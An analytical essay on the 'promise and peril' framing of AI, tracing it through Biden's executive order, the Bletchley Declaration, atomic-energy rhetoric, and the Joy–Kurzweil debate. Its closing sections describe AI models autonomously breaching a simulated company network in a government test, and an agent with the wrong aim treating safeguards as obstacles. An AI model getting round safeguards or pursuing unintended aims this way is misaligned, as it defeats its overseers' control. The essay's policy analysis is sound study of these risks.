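# The "promise and peril" framing of AI: what it assumes and how it shapes public and policy debate

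## What the framing says and the six claims inside it

People who use the promise-and-peril framing describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of large benefits and large harms, and argue that society can secure the benefits and limit the harms if it acts in time. Governments, AI companies, journalists and campaigners all use it, and an earlier generation talked about atomic energy in the same way. The framing is an argument, though it can look like a neutral summary of the facts, and people reject several of its premises.

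The opening paragraph of President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a set of instructions to US federal agencies on AI, contains most of the framing in its five sentences. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it two days later. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, early in what *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dismantling of Biden's AI policies.

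The first reads: "Artificial intelligence (AI) holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril." The word "extraordinary" covers both promise and peril, which makes them seem equally large, and "potential" places both in the future. Further down, though, Biden described some harm as already done, writing that irresponsibly deployed systems "have reproduced and intensified existing inequities". A few months earlier, analysts at the British think tank Chatham House (2023) had objected to this kind of symmetry. They argued that writers on AI policy assume major advances are always imminent, and so tend to give expected benefits the same weight as known shortcomings. The evidence for benefits has grown since then, but "potential for both" still blurs the difference between a documented harm and a hoped-for benefit.

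According to the second sentence, responsible use of AI could help solve urgent problems and make the world more prosperous, productive, innovative and secure. According to the third, irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace and disempower workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. In both sentences the outcome depends on how people use AI. That is a good account of fraud but not of job losses, because a firm that replaces its staff with a cheaper and equally reliable system has used AI responsibly by most ordinary standards, and the staff still lose their jobs. It also doesn't account for systems that cause harm without anyone misusing them. Biden's drafters knew of that possibility, since several pages later the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" (roughly, a large general-purpose model that could threaten security)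 to include models that might escape human control through deception.

In the fourth sentence, Biden made safety a condition of the benefits by saying that realizing them "requires mitigating" the risks. On this reading, safeguards help secure the benefits without reducing them. Biden was more candid in the order's second section, where he called for an approach that "addresses AI's risks without unduly reducing its benefits". The word "unduly" implies that safeguards will reduce the benefits somewhat.

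In the fifth sentence, Biden called for a society-wide effort that includes government, the private sector, academia and civil society. He did not rank these groups there or say what should happen if they want different things. In the next two paragraphs, he gave the governance of AI "the highest urgency" and wrote that "we are more than capable of harnessing AI" for justice, security and opportunity.

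Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at the AI Safety Summit in Britain and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Its first sentence mentions only the promise: AI "presents enormous global opportunities". The second makes safety the condition for realizing them, much as Biden did. The risks first appear in the third paragraph, after the words "Alongside these opportunities".

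The signatories differed from Biden on where harm comes from. They asked for safety in the design, development, deployment and use of AI, while Biden, in his opening, mentioned only its use. They also wrote that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. They warned that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", whether or not anyone intended it. The same framing can therefore accompany quite different accounts of the danger, which call for different remedies, since rules against misuse do little about a system that its own developers cannot control.

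### What a frame is

The usual definition of a frame comes from *Framing* (1993), by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. A writer or speaker frames a subject by picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest, to promote a certain view. Entman wrote that frames define problems, identify their causes, pass moral judgment and suggest remedies. The "cold war" frame in American news did all four. Journalists picked out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

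Biden's opening paragraph performs the same functions in five sentences. The problem is that AI could do great good or great damage, and the cause of the damage is irresponsible use. The words "responsible" and "irresponsible" express the moral judgment, and the remedy is a joint effort to mitigate the risks.

Entman argued that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because people judge an option poorly if they know little about the alternatives. In his example, the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, politicians and journalists argued hard over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone raised negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Debate within the promise-and-peril framing is similarly limited. People dispute which safeguards to adopt and how strict to make them, but pay much less attention to the option of leaving some kinds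 of AI unbuilt. Migineishvili and colleagues cite Kaminski's related criticism of risk regulation in general, that regulators who set out to manage a technology's risks have often already assumed that society will adopt it.

Researchers distinguish equivalence frames, which give the same information in other words, from emphasis frames, which draw attention to a different aspect of the issue (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). The difference affects what one can conclude from experiments on public opinion.

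The classic demonstration of an equivalence frame is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option. Saving 200 people out of 600 and losing 400 are the same outcome, so the wording must account for the difference.

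An emphasis frame also changes which facts are presented. In Brugman's example, a politician who speaks about families losing their homes can stress either of two true points, the children's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters. Promise-and-peril is an emphasis frame, and so are its rivals. A speech about diseases that AI may help to cure contains different information from a speech about a contest with China. If listeners change their minds after one of these speeches, the framing may have swayed them, or they may have learned something new. Some researchers would stop studying emphasis frames because their effects are hard to distinguish from other media effects. Others reply that politicians and journalists mostly frame issues by emphasis, so experiments confined to equivalence frames would miss most real political speech. According to Brugman, about nine in ten frames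 tested in political experiments are emphasis frames.

The promise-and-peril framing also resembles frames from older debates about science. *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by Nisbet and Scheufele, lists frames that recur when people argue about new research. They include social progress, in which science improves lives and solves problems, and Pandora's box, in which science runs out of control. People can use Pandora's box either to call for precaution or to argue for giving up. The list also includes a "third way", a possible compromise between opposed positions. The promise-and-peril framing joins the first two and offers the third as the solution. This may explain some of its appeal to governments, since a speaker can acknowledge both hopes and fears and then present a policy as the reasonable middle.

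### The argument in six claims

Written out as an argument, the framing has six premises. The numbers matter, because critics of the framing attack different ones.

1. The benefits of AI are large. Biden spoke of prosperity and security, and the Bletchley signatories of health, education, food security, science and clean energy.
2. The harms are large. They range from fraud and discrimination to the catastrophic harm that the Bletchley signatories thought possible.
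3. People can separate the two, keeping most of the benefits while they limit the harms. This claim is called separability here. Biden's phrase about not "unduly reducing" the benefits depends on it.
4. People can steer the outcome. Steering means influencing what AI developers build, how fast and for what uses, and it includes the choice not to build something.
5. There is still time, but not much. The Bletchley signatories called late 2023 a "unique moment to act".
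6. Some actor can do the steering. Speakers usually call this actor "we".

The conclusion is that society should keep building AI, with safeguards, and should act now.

The first two claims get most of the attention, but someone who accepts both could still want to halt AI development, or to leave it alone because they expect the benefits to far outweigh the harms. The other four are needed to get from "large benefits and large harms" to "build with safeguards, now". If the benefits cannot be separated from the harms, safeguards either do not work or remove both. If nobody can steer AI development, a government can at best prepare for whatever comes. Claim 5, that there is still time to act but not much, matters because action is pointless if time has run out, and waiting for better evidence may be wiser if there is plenty of it. Claim 6 turns "something should happen" into an instruction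 that a particular person or institution could follow.

Some harm will remain even with good safeguards, so continuing to build AI is better than stopping only if the remaining benefits outweigh the remaining harms. That they do is a further premise, and it usually goes unstated. Claims 1 and 2 do not establish it, because calling both the benefits and the harms "large" does not show which are larger.

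### What the rivals deny

Several other framings compete with this one, and researchers classify them differently. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes separate narratives of promise, fear, ethics and international competition. Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors, whose article the Hertie School (2024) summarized, distinguish four narratives: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and "balanced risks". Supporters of "balanced risks" want policy to cover both present harms and possible catastrophes. Their narrative differs from promise-and-peril because it balances two kinds of risk and leaves out the benefits.

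Sorted by the claims they reject, the main rivals look like this:

- Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, deny claim 2 and also claim 3, because they think the risks minimal and hold that any slowdown destroys benefits.
- Those who warn of extinction and call for a halt deny claim 3 for the most powerful future systems, whose benefits they think nobody yet knows how to obtain safely.
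- Those who describe AI as a race between countries or companies deny claim 6, at least for humanity as a whole, since in their view no competitor can afford to slow down while the others press on.
- Those who see AI as a normal technology deny the second half of claim 5, because they expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.
- Critics who concentrate on present harms also deny claim 6, on the different ground that "we" hides the gap between the people who control AI and the people it hurts.

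Actual positions don't always match the six claims exactly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Fortune (2023) quoted the line and objected that AI could, just as theoretically, end lives too. Andreessen is mainly attacking separability, because if delay kills people, so does a safeguard that causes delay. On the opposite side, the same article reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, believes generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) has no positive use at all. Her denial is much more sweeping, and it rejects claim 1 for that whole class of systems.

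Supporters of a halt still accept much of the framing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene. Its research leaders put the probability above 90 percent without an aggressive near-term policy response. Yet in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. They accept separability for existing AI, and they also accept that governments can steer, that there is still time and that an actor exists. They disagree with the promise-and-peril framing over whether "keep building" follows.

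### Three visions and the agency each allows

The rivals also disagree about who can change the course of AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines this disagreement through one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: MIRI's statement of the problem, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the standpoint of marginalized communities. The paper compares the texts' visions of the future, their views of the social order, the role they give science and technology, and how much human agency they allow.

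Oldenburg and Papyshev find that MIRI leaves a narrow window for action, which only governments acting together can use, by building an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen puts agency in the hands of entrepreneurs and markets and treats regulators as obstacles to progress that would otherwise happen. DAIR puts it in the hands of communities, which it says should take part in research from the first idea to publication and have the right to refuse harmful technology. On their reading, only DAIR allows for refusing to build a technology as a matter of principle.

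Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that, despite these differences, all three rely on the logic of a "critical juncture", in which the future is fixed unless people carry out the intervention that each camp prefers. They call this a shared determinism and warn that it narrows the policies that governments consider. The observation is useful and also applies to promise-and-peril, since claim 5 describes a brief moment on which everything depends. But "determinism" seems too strong, because a warning that disaster will follow unless governments act makes sense only if they are able to act. The choice of texts may also explain some of the agreement. People write manifestos to get others to do something soon, so three manifestos will probably all sound urgent, whatever else their writers believe.

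Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the same criticism to government policy. Biden's order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to decide which AI models came under certain rules. In their view, this equates scale with danger, reduces governance to technical containment and sidelines harms to workers. Their criticism of the threshold is partly fair, but the order was broader. One of its eight guiding principles calls for giving workers a say, including through collective bargaining, and another concerns civil rights. Their description of Trump's 2025 replacement order is easier to accept. The order refers to the need to "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence", which is the language of a race, and its "we" refers only to the United States.

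Each of these texts gives a fairly definite answer to who should steer AI: governments acting together, entrepreneurs, affected communities, or the United States. Biden's opening paragraph and the Bletchley Declaration are much less definite. The declaration's signatories wrote that "all actors have a role to play in ensuring the safety of AI" and assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to developers of the most advanced systems, but they did not settle who would decide if those developers and the governments disagreed. That vagueness probably made it easier for 28 countries to sign.

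## Where the framing came from: atomic energy, then Joy and Kurzweil

President Harry Truman applied the promise-and-peril framing to atomic energy nearly eighty years before Biden's order. On October 3, 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he asked Congress for a law on atomic energy. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy* (1945), he wrote that society had never faced anything "so full of potential danger" and also "so full of promise."

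The message contains all six claims. Truman thought atomic energy might change society more than the wheel or the steam engine had, and that in "ignorant or evil hands" it could bring disaster on the world. He believed people could use the new knowledge for welfare instead of war. He wanted Congress to act promptly by creating an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to own the raw materials and license their use. He warned that without prompt safeguards society could not protect itself, let alone enjoy the benefits. Biden linked safety and benefits in the same way, but the controls Truman proposed were far stricter. Under them, nobody in the United States could have produced, used, imported or exported the relevant substances except on the commission's terms.

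Truman also hoped for international agreements that would lead, if possible, to "the renunciation of the use and development of the atomic bomb", with atomic energy kept for peaceful purposes. In a 1948 speech (Truman Library, 1948), he recalled that the United States had offered in 1946 to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an effective system of international control was in place. The United Nations never adopted the plan.

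In his speeches, Truman reduced all this to one choice, but the remedy and the people responsible for it changed with the audience. In March 1946 he told a conference of churches that mankind stood either in "the doorway to destruction" or on the threshold of history's greatest age, and that only a moral and spiritual awakening could secure the second (Truman Library, 1946). Two months later, at Fordham University, he described the same choice but gave education as the remedy, according to another Truman Library transcript. Introducing a speaker on another occasion, he told the audience that it was "up to you to decide which path we follow".

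President Dwight Eisenhower gave the framing its best-known atomic form in *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He began by saying that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since its first in 1945, that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War, and that the Soviet Union now had atomic weapons too. No defence, he warned, could guarantee the safety of a city. He then said that "this greatest of destructive forces can be developed into a great boon", and to that end proposed that governments contribute uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for agriculture, medicine and electricity.

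Eisenhower also said that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" because the capability already existed. That was true of the physics but much less true of the economics. Two years later, David Woodbury wrote in *Look*, a popular American magazine, that atomic power could not yet compete with coal and oil. The introduction to his article, *The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom* (1955), places its generation "between Hell and Utopia". Some of what Woodbury described was already happening, such as surgeons in Boston locating brain tumours with a radioactive tracer. He also predicted atomic aircraft in perhaps 25 years, piped atomic heating for homes, and nuclear reactions that would melt polar ice to expose minerals. He thought only war could keep such dreams from becoming real.

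Woodbury's last point shows that he and Eisenhower thought the harms and benefits of atomic energy could be separated. In their view, the harm came from bombs and the benefit from reactors and laboratories, so keeping the peace would be enough to secure the benefit. This view doesn't easily account for reactor accidents, radioactive waste, or reactors that help a country build a bomb.

### The peaceful atom and the arms race

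Some historians argue that talk of atomic energy's promise helped governments win acceptance for nuclear weapons. According to *A Thousand Years into One*, a chapter of Jacob Hamblin's *The Wretched Atom* (2021), Democrats were already promoting the peaceful atom before Eisenhower's speech, which people often take for a new beginning. They had promoted radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements, useful as tracers) and the irradiation of seeds to produce useful mutations. Shortly after Truman announced that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb, they called for an atomic Marshall Plan, named after the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In Hamblin's account, politicians talked about the peaceful atom to soften the political consequences of major steps in weapons development, and Eisenhower made this rhetoric bipartisan.

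The historian Tommy Song gives more direct evidence of intent in *'Atoms for Peace' Was Never All That Peaceful* (2023). He quotes a Pentagon official who expected in 1953 that people would accept the bomb "far more readily" if they also saw atomic energy used constructively. In Japan, the CIA worked with the media owner Matsutaro Shoriki, who sponsored an "Atoms for Peace" exhibition in 1955. Soon afterwards, US officials concluded that the Japanese public had come to accept peaceful uses of atomic energy.

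Song also describes harms that the contrast between war and peace obscured. Between 1944 and 1986, miners extracted about 30 million tons of uranium ore from Navajo lands for the US atomic programme, much of it for weapons. Several studies found that Navajo miners had unusually high risks of dying from cancers and respiratory diseases. They were harmed without a nuclear war or the misuse of a reactor.

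This evidence shows that officials used the peaceful atom to make weapons more acceptable, but it does not show that the framing was only a cover. Truman's message to Congress came before the arms race with the Soviet Union, and he used it to suggest giving up the bomb. Eisenhower spoke openly about the weapons, though an audience that has just heard about hydrogen bombs may be especially glad to hear about medicine and electricity. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014), a magazine history of the programme, calls it "partly" a propaganda maneuver and covers its results at length.

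Within a year of the speech, Congress changed the law to let the United States supply nuclear power technology to countries that promised not to build weapons. American officials declassified large amounts of research, trained foreign scientists, sponsored reactors abroad and provided fissionable material. But when Japan and South Korea asked for help building reactors, the United States had to face "its own empty promises", in the words of Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power*.

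As Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* recounts, the United Nations unanimously approved the agency Eisenhower had proposed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in October 1956, and it began work the next year to promote peaceful nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons. It later played a major part in negotiating the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Peter Lavoy, a proliferation expert quoted in Distillations, sees the treaty as a refined version of Atoms for Peace.

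The programme also spread the knowledge it was supposed to keep peaceful. In 1955 India became the first country to receive nuclear material under Atoms for Peace, which also helped train Indian scientists. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Homi Sethna, who later chaired the Indian Atomic Energy Commission, called the original cooperation agreement the "bedrock" of the country's nuclear programme. Pakistan's leaders responded to the test by committing to a bomb, and they too had a Canadian reactor and scientists trained under Atoms for Peace.

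American officials had reason to expect this, because a State Department report had warned in 1946 that countries could too easily divert material from power reactors to weapons. By 1953, though, the Soviet Union had the bomb and secrecy had failed, so the United States could either share nuclear technology under safeguards or let other countries develop it without them. India might have built a bomb anyway, perhaps later. Peaceful and military uses did prove partly separable, since most countries that acquired reactors never built weapons, probably in part because of the safeguards.

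### How "progress" lost its hold

Americans argued more about power plants than about proliferation. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced that argument in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), using television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s. They sorted this material into "interpretive packages". Each package has a central frame and a set of metaphors, catchphrases, historical examples and images, any of which can bring the whole package to mind. People who share a package can still disagree about a particular plant, so a package isn't the same as a position for or against nuclear power.

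The "progress" package dominated for more than two decades. In *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (2015), the historian Mario Del Pero quotes its central idea, that nuclear power was a matter of "society's commitment to technological development and economic growth". Anyone who opposed a reactor therefore seemed to oppose progress. In Del Pero's view, civilian nuclear power helped calm fear of nuclear weapons, and the package appealed to the left as well as the right. Even the radical Students for a Democratic Society imagined in 1962 that nuclear energy would power smaller and more humane communities.

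Several rival packages gained ground in the 1970s. Supporters of "soft paths" wanted conservation and renewable energy, those who used "public accountability" blamed companies that profited from reactors and answered to nobody, and others said that nuclear power cost too much. People who used "runaway" said the technology had already escaped control, like a genie let out of a bottle. "Devil's bargain" is the closest to promise-and-peril. Its users accepted that nuclear power brought real benefits, but they expected terrible harm later and thought withdrawal would get harder the longer society waited. They agreed with the first two of the six claims but denied separability, so they drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same hopes and fears. Olds used a similar method on anti-nuclear rhetoric alone in *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* and also identified a "devil's bargain" package,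 along with "Pandora's box" and two versions of "mirage".

Gamson and Modigliani found that public support for nuclear power had started to fall before the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and that it recovered somewhat once the burst of publicity ended. Del Pero lists earlier causes: a new environmental movement, declining trust in experts and politicians, stricter regulation, and utilities that had oversold their product. President Richard Nixon had predicted that nuclear power would supply half the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about a fifth. Orders for new reactors ended in 1979. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, blames much of the industry's trouble on government subsidies that encouraged utilities to build too many designs at too large a scale, and on regulators who added delay and expense.

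Cost overruns would have hurt the nuclear industry however people talked about it, but the "progress" frame had left its supporters poorly prepared for bad news. They had promised abundance under expert control, so each accident or overrun counted against the experts as well as the plant. The next round of promotion was more modest. In 2001, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the George W. Bush administration presented nuclear power as a "middle way" to energy independence.

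### Joy's case for giving some research up

By 2000 the argument had moved on to other technologies. That April, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. But he did not oppose technology, and he wrote that each of the three offered "untold promise".

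1. The products of these technologies may be able to copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered organism or tiny robot can become many.
2. Making them will require knowledge and no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups and even individuals could cause mass destruction.
3. Companies are developing them for profit under competitive pressure, and nobody profits from publicizing the dangers.
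4. The other ways out fail. Colonizing space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the problem with them. Defensive "shields" could not be ready in time, and they would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. An artificial immune system for the biosphere, for example, might attack the biosphere.
5. The only realistic option left is "relinquishment", which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

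Joy expected readers to call relinquishment impossible, so he cited a precedent. The United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons after concluding that they would be hard to invent but easy for others to copy, and international conventions later banned biological and chemical weapons. He thought that inspectors could verify relinquishment too, but that this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, less commercial secrecy and privacy, and scientists willing to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

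The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The American decision also concerned weapons, which have few commercial uses, whereas Joy wanted to restrict research that might cure diseases. He conceded that his three technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", unlike nuclear technology, which he considered "reasonably separable". India's test suggests that even nuclear technology is hard to separate in this way, which somewhat strengthens his case for relinquishment.

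Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years, but it hasn't happened. He also expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, which seems much more plausible now than it did to many of his critics. This record doesn't settle whether relinquishment was a good idea, but the missed assembler forecast shows why it would be difficult, because governments would have to decide which knowledge is too dangerous before anyone knows what it leads to.

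### Kurzweil's reply

Joy had first become alarmed after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and live almost forever. Kurzweil answered him that October in an essay called *Promise and Peril* (2000), disputing only Joy's remedy, not the dangers. He wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were infeasible, and that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

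His first reason was how much relinquishment would sacrifice. Few people in 2000 would want to return to the short, disease-filled lives of two centuries earlier, and millions with cancer were waiting for treatments that biotechnology might provide. He then argued that nobody could stop the work. Nanotechnology was advancing through countless projects with different aims, as part of a trend toward miniaturization across all of technology, so no government could end it by cancelling a single project. Because of competition, giving it up would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Finally, he argued that a broad ban would drive research underground and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on deadly expertise.

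Kurzweil therefore recommended "fine-grained" relinquishment within a field that continues to advance. Nanotechnologists could agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or could make such devices depend on a central server for the copying instructions. Regulation, police surveillance and defensive technologies would deal with the remaining risks. As evidence that this could work, he cited computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks.

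Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses supports less than he wanted. Engineers built defences against viruses by watching attacks, repairing the damage and trying again. Kurzweil replied, probably correctly, that a deadly threat would provoke a much more intense response, but that would help little if the first failure killed too many people to allow a second attempt.

Kurzweil's view of whether technology's benefits can be separated from its risks also contains a tension. He quoted a passage arguing that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, then revealed that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, who had murdered people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. Kurzweil agreed that benefits and risks are deeply entangled, and he argued against banning whole fields because a ban would destroy the benefits too. But if the entanglement is as deep as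 Kaczynski thought, narrow bans should fail as well. Kurzweil's position works only if benefits and risks are entangled across a field but can be separated in particular designs. That may be right for some technologies, and he gave plausible examples, but it has to be shown case by case.

Kurzweil and Joy were closer than their reputations suggest. Joy wanted to stop some research and Kurzweil accepted some prohibitions, so they disagreed about what Kurzweil called the "granularity" of the restrictions. They differed more in how Kurzweil set out the options. He described three stages people often go through when thinking about new technology: wonder at its potential, dread of its dangers, and then the realization that "the only viable and responsible path" is a careful course between them. In this sequence, someone who has studied the dangers and concluded that a field should stop can only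 be stuck at the second stage. In a 2003 interview excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil said more bluntly that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that "there is no alternative" to developing laws and defences quickly.

Kurzweil's position comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt, although he thought people could still influence how a technology turned out. He also combined two different arguments, that the technology was inevitable and that giving it up would be "economic suicide." If a technology is inevitable, it makes no sense to warn anyone against giving it up. The economic argument is a reason for one country not to stop alone, but it leaves open whether all countries could stop together, as Truman had proposed for the bomb. Truman failed, but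 he treated renunciation as something governments could choose, while Kurzweil ruled out that choice for whole fields of technology before the discussion of safeguards began.

### What the atomic precedent can show about AI

The atomic case shows that officials can sincerely warn of catastrophe while using a promised benefit to make a dangerous programme acceptable. It also shows that a single institution may struggle to both promote a technology and protect the public from it. The law gave the AEC both duties for civilian nuclear power, a conflict of interest that, as Del Pero recounts, lasted until the United States created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. A government risks the same conflict if it asks one agency to speed up the adoption of AI and police its safety.

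The comparison with atomic energy is a much weaker guide to whether people can control AI. Nuclear safeguards depend on uranium being hard to mine and refine, and on instruments that can detect test explosions. Governments also ran the early work, so Truman could ask Congress to take over the whole field. Training the most capable AI models also has physical requirements, since it takes enormous numbers of specialized chips that inspectors could in principle find and count. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Private companies build most of these models and have customers waiting for them.

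The world's survival since 1945 doesn't prove that careful steering works, either. According to Meyer's *How to Save the World*, about 12,000 nuclear weapons remain in at least nine countries, and we can't tell from a single history without a nuclear war how likely one was. People who favour faster development draw a different lesson from the same decades. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if the number of American reactors had kept growing after Three Mile Island and they had displaced other power sources. The estimate assumes the boom in reactor building would have continued, but rising costs might have ended it even without an accident. Still, coal smoke killed people while the reactors went unbuilt, and the history should include those deaths as much as the Navajo miners'.

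## Weighing benefits against harms

As with atomic energy, a fair assessment of AI has to count losses on both sides. Two findings from late 2026 suggest that AI's benefits and harms could both be very large.

The finding about benefits comes from a study of a medical diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also presents the system. Most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans all at once and produces a diagnosis. MAI-DxO instead works step by step, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It selects questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. An orchestrator component organizes these steps by simulating a panel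 of clinical experts.

The researchers tested MAI-DxO on simulations of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It named the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

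The finding about harms comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted weak route, and its defences were stronger. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulated networks before. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

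The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the staff intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. The institute still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw.

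The first strength of the promise-and-peril framing is that people who use it can accept both findings. An accelerationist who calls the risks minimal has to explain away Zero Energy, and a critic who sees no use for AI has to explain away the diagnoses. But the framing's conclusion also depends on separability, the claim that people can keep most of the benefits while limiting the harms.

### Four ways that AI causes harm

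Agreeing that AI is risky doesn't help much with policy. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* says the harder question is "where the risk attaches" and whether a proposed remedy targets that point. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers and the public, sorts AI harms into six categories: disinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. These categories help decide what to protect, but judging whether a harm can be separated from AI's benefits also requires knowing what causes it. Hackers, a software fault or a system beyond its developers' control could each shut down a hospital's computers, and each would call for a different safeguard.

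The opening of Biden's order describes misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm. Finding a hole in a network takes the same skill whether the user wants to exploit it or close it, so a developer who removes that skill from a model also takes it away from defenders. The developer can instead control who uses it. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk scale. According to Thesis9, the company launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, with monitoring.

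This is some evidence for separability, since defenders keep most of the benefit, but it is limited. The institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards for its tests, so the results can't show how well those safeguards hold. Vetting users also works only as long as nobody steals the model and no other developer releases an equally capable one without such controls. If either happens, potential victims have to protect themselves. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was already telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

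Accidents are the most favourable case for separability. An accident here is a failure that nobody wants, such as a wrong diagnosis, and a system that makes fewer mistakes is usually both safer and more useful. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, reports that OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, diagnosed 78.6 percent of the test cases correctly at an estimated cost of $7,850. Adding the orchestrator raised accuracy to 79.9 percent and cut the cost to $2,397. Raising accuracy to 85.5 percent brought the cost back up to $7,184. Engineers can often make a system safer and more useful at once, but beyond some point they have to pay for each further reduction in errors.

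A system may also act against its developers' intent, and the danger may then come from the same abilities that make it valuable. Companies want AI agents that can take a broad goal, make a plan and get around obstacles without asking for help, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. An agent with those abilities and the wrong aim could treat a safeguard as another obstacle. Developers can require a person to approve its actions or restrict what it can reach, but these measures also make it slower and less useful. To keep the full benefit, developers would have to ensure that the agent has the aims they intended, which current methods do imperfectly. This is why MIRI rejects separability for future superintelligence.

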